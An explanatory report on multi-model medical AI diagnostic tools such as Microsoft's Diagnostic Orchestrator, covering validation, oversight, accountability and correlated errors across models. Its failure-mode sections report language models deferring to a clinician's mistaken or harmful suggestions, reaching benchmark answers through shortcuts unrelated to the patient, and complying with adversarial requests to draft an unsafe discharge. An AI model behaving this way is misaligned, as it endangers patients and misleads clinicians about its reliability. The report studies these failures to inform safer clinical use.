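# Oversight of medical AI tools that combine several language models: validation, human supervision and accountability

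## What a multi-model diagnostic tool is and how one works

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations to help with a decision. A simple example is a pop-up warning that two drugs interact badly. A far more ambitious program reads a patient's notes and proposes a diagnosis, and in the last few years developers have begun to build such programs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these tools put a case to several language models, or to one model several times, and combine the replies into a single recommendation. A tool whose recommendation draws on two or more different models is a multi-model tool. How it can be tested, what a supervising doctor can reasonably notice, and who is accountable for its errors all depend on how it gets from the patient's notes to a recommendation.

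*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft's AI division, traces efforts to automate diagnosis back to work on kidney disease in 1968 and to later programs for pathology and trauma care. Those programs calculated with explicit probabilities, and experts had to supply the figures linking each finding to each disease. The work this took was a major reason the programs did not come into general use.

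A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time, and it needs no such table. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text, which sets the billions of internal numbers (the weights) that determine its predictions, and then trains it further to follow instructions. A prompt is the text that a user or another program sends to the model. Most models choose each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. A hospital's software usually reaches such a model over a network, on computers that the hospital does not control.

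These tools produce, or work towards, a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. Chest pain, for example, may come from a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the main artery or acid reflux. Much of a clinician's work is asking questions and running tests until the list is short enough to act on. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, call a comprehensive differential a cornerstone of medicine. In their test, the model received a summary of the whole case and had to list ten possible diagnoses.

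Bayes' rule revises such a list by multiplying the probability of each disease by the chance that the disease would produce the new finding, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. In an invented example, three diseases start at 60%, 30% and 10%, and the new finding occurs in 10%, 20% and 80% of patients with each disease, respectively. The products are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.08, which rescale to 30%, 30% and 40%, so the disease that was least likely is now the most likely.

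### Four designs that look alike on the screen

The component models are the language models that a diagnostic tool calls on. The orchestrator is the software that controls which model or role gets which question, in what order, and what happens to the replies. When several replies have to become one recommendation, a merging step combines them. This step can be a vote, a fixed rule, or a further call to a language model instructed to pick the best answer. The configuration is the exact set of model versions, prompts, roles and merging rule in use at a given moment. Changing any of these creates a new configuration, even if the tool's name and screen stay the same.

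A multi-model tool draws on replies from at least two different component models, usually from different companies, to make a recommendation for a single patient. *HealthProcessAI* describes a tool from a neighbouring field, process mining, which uses hospital records to reconstruct how patients move through care. Its orchestrator merged reports from five models, made by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, into one and found 85% agreement on the major findings, though agreement does not show that the findings were correct. The tool was a proof of concept and did not diagnose patients.

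A single-model panel is a tool in which one language model plays several roles, such as proposer and critic. The roles share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. Each role's output typically becomes part of the next role's prompt, so the result can read like the minutes of a meeting.

Repeated runs are simpler still. The orchestrator sends one model the same prompt several times and takes the most common or the best answer. The answers may differ because the model's output is partly random. How much they differ gives some idea of how consistent the model is on that case, but not of how a different model would have answered.

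A router selects one model for each case based on its contents, for example one vendor's model for a skin photograph and another's for a page of blood results. A hospital may use models from five companies over a year, but only one model answers each case, so there is no second answer to merge or compare with the first.

A tool counts as multi-model if replies from at least two different models went into a single recommendation for one patient. This includes a panel whose critic runs on a second company's model, and a tool that merges replies from an older and a newer model from the same company.

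### Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator

The best-known system is Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO, or DxO). Nori and colleagues designed it with physicians and tested it in a simulation built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. DxO starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. A request for a complete blood count gets a result, for instance, but a request for "blood work" is too vague. If the published case never mentioned a test, the gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the rest of the file, because a missing result could hint that the test was not useful for the diagnosis. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), most medical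 AI instead takes in symptoms, laboratory results and images all at once.

Inside DxO, one language model plays five doctors.

- As Dr. Hypothesis, the model keeps a list of the three likeliest conditions, with a probability for each, and revises it in the manner of Bayes' rule after every new finding.
- As Dr. Test-Chooser, it picks up to three tests per round, the ones that would best separate the leading candidates.
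- As Dr. Challenger, it plays devil's advocate. It looks for signs that the panel has fastened on an early idea, points out findings that do not fit, and proposes tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
- As Dr. Stewardship, it argues for the cheaper of two equally informative tests and can veto an expensive one that would add little.
- As Dr. Checklist, it makes sure, without joining the discussion, that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning hangs together.

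DxO works through prompts alone and does not change the model's weights. The probabilities on Dr. Hypothesis's list are therefore presumably numbers the model writes out, not the output of a separate statistical program like those of the older tradition.

The roles then go through a structured exchange, which Nori and colleagues call a "Chain of Debate", and the panel must choose one of three actions: ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only if its certainty has passed a threshold. After questions or tests, the gatekeeper returns the answers and another round begins. The panel can give only one diagnosis, which ends the case.

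The developers can insert a budget tracker between the decision to test and the order itself. The tracker is another language model call that estimates the cost of the work-up so far and of each proposed test, and the panel may cancel tests once it has these estimates. In the simulation, a physician visit costs $300, and most test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 list.

Nori and colleagues ran the system in five variants. In the simplest, the panel must make a diagnosis from the opening sentences of the case alone. In the second, it may ask questions but not order tests. The third has the budget tracker and a spending limit, and the fourth has neither. The fifth, the ensemble, runs several complete panels independently and in parallel on the same case, and an additional panel then reviews their conclusions and selects the final diagnosis. The ensemble therefore combines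 two of the designs described above, repeated runs and a single-model panel, and adds a merging step. Its cost includes every test ordered by any panel, with duplicates counted once. The extra tests are harmless in a simulation, but a real patient would have to undergo the blood draws and scans ordered by several panels.

In one case from the preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone with a short prompt, focused on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In DxO, Dr. Hypothesis noted in the first round that the timing suggested exposure to something toxic inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted to drinking it. Tests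 for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, and DxO reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

The developers picked this case as an illustration, so it shows how the panel can help but is little evidence of how often it does. In the preprint's comparisons with o3 working alone, DxO also ran on o3, so the information about hand sanitizer that the panel needed was already in the model. The roles brought it out by requiring an explicit list of possibilities and a cheap question before an expensive scan. DoNews, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), retells a similar example from the later version of the study, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026. A patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5 on its own looked for nerve disorders. The same model inside DxO connected the bleeding gums with a past gastric bypass and a diet almost without fruit, ordered a vitamin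 C level, and found scurvy.

### One company's model at a time

Microsoft's tool runs on one model at a time. Nori and colleagues write that "a single language model role-plays five distinct medical personas". They also tested models from Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, swapping the model and rerunning the whole panel of personas each time to find out whether the orchestration helped there too. Models from different companies never worked together on a case. Much of the press got this wrong. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*, wrote that the tool "brings together several AI models", including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. PYMNTS, in *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*, reported that it "does not use a single model".

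DoNews reports that the *Science* version kept this design, with one underlying model in all five roles. Microsoft tried models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of DxO, says in a diagram caption that the tool "turns any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians", meaning any single model. The announcement is easy to misread on this point because, in the sentence after it introduces DxO, it says that "orchestrating multiple language models will be critical" to complex clinical work. The experiment did use other language models, but as part of the test rather than part of DxO. The gatekeeper ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, and an automated judge that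 marked the diagnoses ran on o3.

Oversight of such a tool should take into account whether its roles are played by one model or by several. If all five roles in a single-model panel agree, one model has raised no objection under five sets of instructions. Dr. Challenger can catch a hasty conclusion but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and if the model has learned something false about a drug, all five roles share the error. Agreement among models from three vendors might be stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether those models err independently, which nobody should assume.

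A hospital also has more to keep track of with a three-vendor tool than with a single-model panel, which has one model supplier and one version number. The three-vendor tool sends patient data to three companies, each of which may change its model at a different time. After a bad recommendation, somebody has to work out whether the fault lay in one reply, in several, or in the merging step. Microsoft's published results, in which DxO did far better than generalist physicians on hard cases, are for a single-model panel, so a hospital that bought a three-vendor tool because of them would be relying on a study of a different design.

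Nori and colleagues claim that hospitals benefit from being able to replace the model. With a model-agnostic design, one that works with any underlying language model, a health system does not need to "version chase" each new release. It can change the model and keep the roles, the debate and the cost checks. The claim has some support. The team developed DxO mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, yet the panel also raised the accuracy of models from several other companies. The team also kept the five roles when it moved from o3 in the preprint to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in the *Science* version.

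But results obtained with one model do not carry over to another. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel was right on almost 87% of the complex cases with GPT-5.5 and only about 69% with Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the model therefore changes how often the tool is right, possibly by a lot, so a hospital with DxO still has a fairly strong reason to move to the next version. The hospital would not have to rebuild the orchestrator, but it would have to check the new configuration.

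### Use and trials in late 2026

DxO has not yet been used to treat patients. In 2025 King and Nori described it as a research demonstration without approval for clinical use. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to The Express Tribune, researchers will test whether the tool can triage patients in emergency department waiting rooms, or sort them by who needs care first. Patients will receive their normal care, according to Begeek, and those who consent will also talk to the AI. The researchers will then compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. Microsoft gave no start date (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Because the tool's output is not supposed to affect treatment, the study should show how good the assessments are with real patients,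 but not what happens when physicians act on them.

Google has gone further in testing its system with patients. In early October 2026, the same Boston hospital reported a feasibility study of AMIE, Google's conversational medical AI. In the study, 98 patients chatted with AMIE by text from home and then came to their clinic appointment. According to DoNews, a physician supervised every conversation live, and the treating doctor could read the transcript or a summary before the appointment. DoNews does not say whether AMIE uses one model or several, so we cannot draw conclusions from the study about panels or multi-model tools.

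The products clinicians already use every day do more routine work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that health organisations could connect ChatGPT for Healthcare to patient information in Epic, a widely used electronic record system, so that staff can review test results and medication changes before a visit. Microsoft reported in March that more than 100,000 clinicians use its Dragon Copilot, which drafts notes and referral letters.

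### An invented case: chest pain in the emergency department

In this invented example, a man arrives in an emergency department at night with severe chest pain. The nurse's notes record that the pain came on suddenly and goes through to his back. The orchestrator in the department's multi-model tool sends the notes to three models from three vendors. Two return "heart attack", and the third returns "aortic dissection", a tear in the wall of the main artery. The tool merges the outputs by majority vote, so the physician's screen shows only "heart attack", and the third output stays in the tool's log. If the third model is right, this result could harm the patient, because treatment for a heart attack commonly includes blood thinners, which can be dangerous for someone with a dissection.

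The software has not malfunctioned. A vote counts replies without factoring in how much harm each mistake would do. If the rule had been to show a warning whenever any reply mentioned dissection, the same three replies would have produced a very different message for the physician. Whoever chose the vote made a clinical decision months earlier, without knowing the patients it would affect.

The other designs might have handled this case differently. A router might have sent the notes to the third model alone, and the screen would have shown dissection with no sign that the other two models would have given different diagnoses. Five runs of the first model might have produced five votes for a heart attack. In a single-model panel, Dr. Challenger might have focused on the back pain and asked for a scan of the aorta.

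Two of the three models made the same mistake here. If each were wrong on one case in ten and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one case in a hundred. Errors are correlated when different models fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Validation means showing, with evidence, that a tool does its job for the patients and users its makers had in mind, and it includes checking for correlated errors. The tool's job depends on its intended use, which is the maker's stated purpose for the product and largely determines how the law treats it. For example, suggesting diagnoses for a physician to consider is a different intended use from identifying heart attacks.

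The physician has read the nurse's note about the man's back. Accepting the screen's answer anyway would be an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is wrong. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop an AI system, and a screen that hides a two-to-one split between the models weakens it. If the man is harmed, someone should be accountable, which means having a duty to explain and answer for the outcome. This duty is broader than legal liability to pay for the harm. It could fall on the physician, the hospital, the company that chose the voting method, or any of the three vendors, including the one whose model gave the right answer.

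## How medical language models go wrong

Two of the three models in the chest pain case answered "heart attack" for a man whose notes pointed to a torn aorta. The answer alone does not show why they were wrong. The models may have stopped at the most common explanation, followed a guess that somebody had typed into the notes, or never received the sentence about the man's back. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a second model is much more likely to repeat some of them than others.

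### Invented facts and missing steps

Researchers usually call it hallucination when a language model states something that has no basis in the patient's notes or in medical knowledge, such as a potassium level that nobody measured. In a misinterpretation, the model gets the meaning of a real finding wrong. In an omission, the model leaves out a step that the patient needs, though everything it writes may be true.

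*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* counts these three errors separately in models' answers to questions about radiology. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, gave faulty answers 16.1% of the time, mainly because of omissions and misinterpretations. In the diagnostic confidence category, it left something out of 30.2% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for xAI's Grok. In medical advice, omissions seem to do more damage than invented facts, the best-known failure of language models.

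Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, changed details to hide the patients' identities, and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in response. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model causes a harm of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and a harm of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. A harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

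The current version of the study covers 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools, which the team tested between April and June 2026. A doctor who followed a system's advice exactly would have put patients at risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than four fifths of the severe errors. For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and found that it would have put patients at risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

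Errors of commission were rarer but could be alarming. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab with blue skin and unstable blood pressure, and her doctor asked whether she could continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with extra medication and a slower drip.

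The rates depend partly on how another language model marked the answers. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it was strict, often recording an omission when an answer implied a step without stating it. Many of the missing steps concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well add unprompted. The cases also came from outpatient care, where few patients are in immediate danger, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a tool would endanger someone in an emergency department.

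The four clinical tools, which look up guidelines and articles before they answer, had the lowest error rates. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that found nearly the opposite ranking. In that study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outscored two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Both results may be right, because a tool can score lower on a benchmark and still leave out fewer of the steps that a patient needs.

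### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Clinicians use the term premature closure for committing to a diagnosis before gathering enough information. It differs from omission because the resulting plan may be complete and still treat the wrong disease.

In 2025, Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, for *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026). The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model worked through the cases in stages, first choosing all the conditions that belonged in the differential diagnosis, then the tests, then the final diagnosis and the treatment. Medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answer key.

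Models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but usually got the final diagnosis right. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and narrow them down. Both old and new models showed this pattern.

The 80% figure sounds worse than it is because a response passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that missed one condition out of eight failed just like one that missed all eight. Average accuracy over all the questions was between 81% and 90%. The final diagnosis questions also come after the test results, which would make them easier for anyone. No physicians took the test for comparison. The team left the optional reasoning settings off. These settings let a model work through a problem at length before it answers, and a hospital would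 probably want them on.

A more lenient marking scheme gives very different results. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) asked physicians only whether a model had offered the relevant alternatives. OpenAI's o3 received full marks in about 95% of ratings, although the physicians agreed poorly with one another on this criterion. Rao and colleagues therefore show that models rarely produce a complete differential, which is a weakness, but they do not show that models consider only one disease.

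Tests in which the model has to look for information itself give better evidence of early stopping. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), the most frequent errors were premature closure and search satisficing (ending the search as soon as something plausible turns up). The models consistently found the right category of disease but not the exact subtype. In blood cancers, for instance, a vague differential diagnosis can mean that nobody orders the right genetic tests.

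The same thing happens with images. In *ClinEdge*, published in October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan gave seven frontier systems 32 real cases, each with a scan or other image and a short description, and nineteen physicians reviewed all 224 grades. The models tended to stop reading an image at the first finding. For example, a fracture on an X-ray could keep a model from reporting a tumour beside it. The researchers chose cases with a feature known to defeat pattern-matching, so their results show that current models still have this weakness but not how often it would matter in everyday practice.

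### Deference to a mistaken suggestion

A model can also go wrong through deference, or sycophancy, which means adopting a user's view whether or not that view is right. In this case the user, rather than the model, commits early to a diagnosis, and the model might have reached the right one from the notes alone.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect by having each model work through a case twice, with and without a clinician's opinion. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 21 variants that differed mostly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. In the misleading version of the opinion, the list of diagnoses omitted the correct one and the plan included harmful steps. They told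 the model in the prompt to do its own analysis.

A misleading expert opinion made models less likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. A good opinion helped every model, by 20.4 points on average, but some of that gain was surely copying, because the expert's list contained the right answer.

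Physicians graded the harmful steps by how badly they could hurt the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. But the models did not repeat the steps in every run. When the team kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average rate for potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. This filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful recommendations.

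A model that rarely changes its diagnosis is safer when the clinician is wrong but less useful when the clinician is right, because it may reject good advice along with bad. With reasoning on, GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one only 6% to 7% of the time, but when its own diagnosis was wrong, it accepted a clinician's correct argument only 26% to 28% of the time. GPT-4o gave way in nearly every case, whether the clinician was right or wrong.

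When Lopez and colleagues put a statement of doubt beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's opinion, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost. However, the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Hospitals can also have the model answer before the clinician enters an opinion, as the team recommends for models that agree too readily.

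### Wording, language and patient group

A model's answer can also change with details that should not matter, even when nobody has suggested an answer. For each NOHARM case, specialists chose ten alterations, such as an extra item of medical history, that did not change the correct advice. Every model scored worse on the altered cases, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general-purpose models.

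*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes a similar problem with emotional language. When the case contained emotional content, GPT-5's score on one of the paper's measures fell by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98. This was the largest fall among the four frontier models tested. The others were Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. Frightened patients often describe their symptoms in emotional language, so this weakness is likely to matter in an emergency department.

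The language a case is written in can matter too. Bazoge and colleagues at Nantes University Hospital wrote 180 short cases in French and translated them into English. They queried GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-405B in August and September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3 on 29 July 2025. They also tested BioMistral-7B, a small medical model. Two physicians scored each model's diagnosis and reasoning on an 18-point scale.

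Four of the five models did better in English than in French, by 0.37 points for DeepSeek-R1 and up to 0.91 for Llama. Most of the gap was in the reasoning. Only Llama's final diagnoses were significantly less accurate in French. o3 showed no overall difference, but its typical answer received the maximum score in both languages, so harder cases might still reveal a gap.

These differences are small, and both languages have plenty of medical text. The study does not rule out much worse performance in a language with little medical text online. None of the newer studies described here repeats the comparison, so o3, from 2025, is the most recent model with a result.

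Models can also give different groups of patients different advice without a medical reason. If two patients have the same symptoms and risks but differ in race or income, a model that recommends a scan for only one of them has treated them unequally. Age and sex can justify different advice because they change the likelihood of many diseases. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models in Healthcare* traces unjustified differences to biases in training data, which models tend to reproduce. Lopez and colleagues cite earlier findings of race-based medical misconceptions and of care recommendations that varied with patients' social background.

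To measure whether a model treats groups of patients differently, a researcher has to change the patient's group and hold everything else constant. Rao and colleagues found no consistent difference in failure rates between male and female patients, which is mildly reassuring. But the men and women in their 29 cases had different illnesses, so a model could have treated otherwise identical men and women differently without the study detecting it.

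### Right answers by shortcuts

A model can also reach a correct answer through a shortcut, a pattern unrelated to the patient, such as a habit of the people who write exam questions. The shortcut raises the model's test score but fails on real patients, where the pattern is absent.

Researchers can expose a shortcut by removing the evidence that the answer should depend on. One team did this in a stress test of models that read both text and images, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or 2025. The team selected *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that should be impossible to answer without the picture, then deleted the picture. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

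With the image still missing, the team replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones, and GPT-5's score dropped to exactly 20%. Its extra marks had apparently come from clues in the original options. The researchers also tried swapping the picture for one that supported a different option. A model that relied on the picture should have switched to that option, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

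GPT-4o answered only 3.4% of the questions correctly when their images were missing, because it often declined to answer. A doctor would want it to decline in that situation, but the accuracy score counted refusals as wrong answers.

GPT-5 got 66% of the same questions right with the pictures in place, so the models were not ignoring images altogether. But the result weakens other evidence. Rao and colleagues found Gemini 3.0 Pro nine points more accurate on questions with images than on those without, but we cannot tell how much the images contributed unless someone repeats the test with them removed.

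Exams can also overstate a model's ability by rewarding recall. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a test in prenatal diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on matching questions. On questions about individual patients, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

### Misplaced confidence

A model shows misplaced confidence when it gives a definite answer and the evidence does not support one. It may have already read everything available, so telling it to keep reading would not help. It needs to ask for more information, decline to answer, or send the patient to someone who can examine them.

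Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) count this as a form of premature closure in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They took medical exam questions, deleted the correct option from half of them, and told the models they could abstain. They also used 861 open-ended health questions and 191 adversarial requests that physicians wrote to push models into unsafe answers. They ran each test with an ordinary prompt and with a safety prompt that urged caution. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model committed to an answer when it should not have, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt.

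| Model | US exam questions with no correct option | Open-ended health questions | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

The most cautious model varied by task. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions, GPT-5.4 on the open-ended questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on the adversarial requests. The safety prompt helped everywhere, but Grok 3's large improvement on the exam questions came with fewer correct answers to the answerable ones.

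The models were more cautious when a question sounded urgent. When essential details were missing, they answered too readily in 5% to 36% of cases if the question sounded urgent, but in 73% to 96% if it sounded harmless. This is a problem for a diagnostic tool, because a serious disease can begin with mild and vague symptoms.

Language models judged the open-ended answers in this study, so the exact rates should be read with some caution. The exam result hardly depends on a judge, since the model either picked an option or abstained. The test is somewhat artificial, though. Exam questions almost always have a right answer, and a model may have learned to expect one, whereas a patient's record may not provide one.

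### The objection that the models are out of date

By the time a journal publishes a test of medical language models, the companies that make them have usually released newer ones. A tool's developer can reasonably argue that a hospital in late 2026 should not judge the tool by GPT-4o's mistakes.

Some failures are much less common in newer models. GPT-4o was among the models most likely to repeat harmful suggestions, and newer models with reasoning switched on did much better. The gap between English and French was no longer detectable with o3. Rao and colleagues found that newer releases generally did better than their predecessors. Failure rates from 2024 are therefore probably wrong for current tools.

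Newer models are not better in every respect. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 chose an answer to 81% of the US exam questions that had no correct answer, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 55%. NOHARM also provides recent evidence, since it covers models from 2026. No later study in this report repeats Rao and colleagues' staged test, but Handler and colleagues found unjustified commitment in GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model Rao and colleagues tested.

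Researchers can also rerun many of the tests when a new model appears. Wu and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard and keep 70% of their cases private, so that a model cannot score well by memorising the published ones. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* goes further by using software agents that keep rewriting the test cases to find problems with robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. This responds to the concern that a fixed test goes out of date or that developers train their models to pass it.

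The reply holds for the types of failure but only partly for their rates. A hospital can use the older studies as a list of failures to check for, but it has to measure the rates itself on the configuration it intends to use, which may well include a model that is no longer the newest.

### What a second model could expose

A model makes some errors only occasionally, such as the harmful steps that appeared in just a few of Lopez and colleagues' 20 runs. Running the same model several times can filter these errors out.

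Other errors are specific to one model, and a different model can help catch them. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* introduced a contradiction in 40 cases. In five of them, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment while the three other frontier models kept theirs. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful omissions from 0 to 4. In one of its scenarios about harm reduction (advice that makes a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while Claude Opus scored 0 and three other models scored 0.2. Much deference, many invented facts and some sensitivity to wording are probably also specific to particular models, because models differ widely in how prone they are to these errors.

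A second model helps only if somebody sees its answer. In one of Handler and colleagues' adversarial requests, the user asked for notes sending a five-year-old home with antibiotics despite clear signs of appendicitis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The other four models complied, although two of them mentioned the risk, so a majority vote would have favored discharge.

A second model probably shares some of the first model's failures. Rao and colleagues found that some cases were hard for models from every company. In another *IatroBench* scenario, all six models scored 2 or 3 for harmful omission. All five models that Handler and colleagues tested answered too readily when a question was vague and sounded harmless. These studies do not establish why, but two likely reasons are that the models have similar training material and that developers reward them for giving an answer.

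Gaps in medical knowledge are the clearest case. If researchers have never studied a drug in pregnant women, no model can have learned its effects on them from published papers. Bazoge and colleagues point out that much clinical knowledge never enters the training data, partly because privacy rules keep it in hospital records. A model from another company is unlikely to fill these gaps, but a tool that searches current guidelines might partly fill them.

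Errors and gaps in the patient's notes affect every model that reads them. If the nurse in the chest pain case had not recorded that the pain went through to the man's back, all three models would have worked from the same incomplete notes and might well have returned "heart attack". If the nurse had instead written "probably a heart attack", all three would have received the same suggestion. In either case, the physician would have seen a unanimous result, and asking the patient where it hurt would have been the surest way to discover the mistake.

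## Whether combining models removes their errors

A hospital that pays for three companies' models instead of one expects fewer wrong diagnoses. The usual reason for expecting this goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the jury grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, finds the same reasoning behind panels of language models.

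Applied to a multi-model tool, the argument has three premises:

1. Each component model is right more often than not.
2. The models' errors are independent, so one model's mistake does not make another's more likely.
3. The merging step keeps the right answer when the models have supplied it.

If all three hold, the tool should beat its average component model comfortably, and a unanimous answer should almost never be wrong.

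### Accuracy on hard cases

The first premise has to hold for the kind of case the tool is used on. A model's average accuracy can hide a group of patients for whom the premise fails. A model that diagnoses 90% of chest pain correctly could still miss most aortic dissections, because dissections are rare and can look like heart attacks. When models are usually wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If three independent models are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right in only 35% of cases.

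Current systems do score below one half on difficult material. In the set of 32 deliberately hard cases that Sharma and colleagues assembled, the best of seven systems passed eight. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems picked the same wrong option, so a vote would have produced the wrong answer. Six of the seven also ordered the same work-up for serious disease in a patient whose notes contained a harmless explanation for the alarming symptoms. The premise probably holds in routine care, but physicians are most likely to want a second opinion on hard cases.

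### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two models are each wrong with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *p*². Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's mistake tells us nothing about the other's and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. Then:

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two errors is the probability that both occur minus *p*², and dividing it by the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), gives *r*. The first term in the formula, *p*², is the overlap expected by chance, and the second, *rp*(1 − *p*), is the overlap from shared weaknesses.

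Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general version, in which the two error rates can differ. They tested 15 models on true and false statements, partly by reading the models' internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model is wrong on one case in ten, both are wrong on 4.2% of cases when they come from the same family and 3.3% when they don't, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

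A hospital that knows only how accurate two models are cannot tell how often both will be wrong on the same case. If one model is wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent. That rate is ten times higher, at 5%, if the weaker model is also wrong on every case the better one gets wrong.

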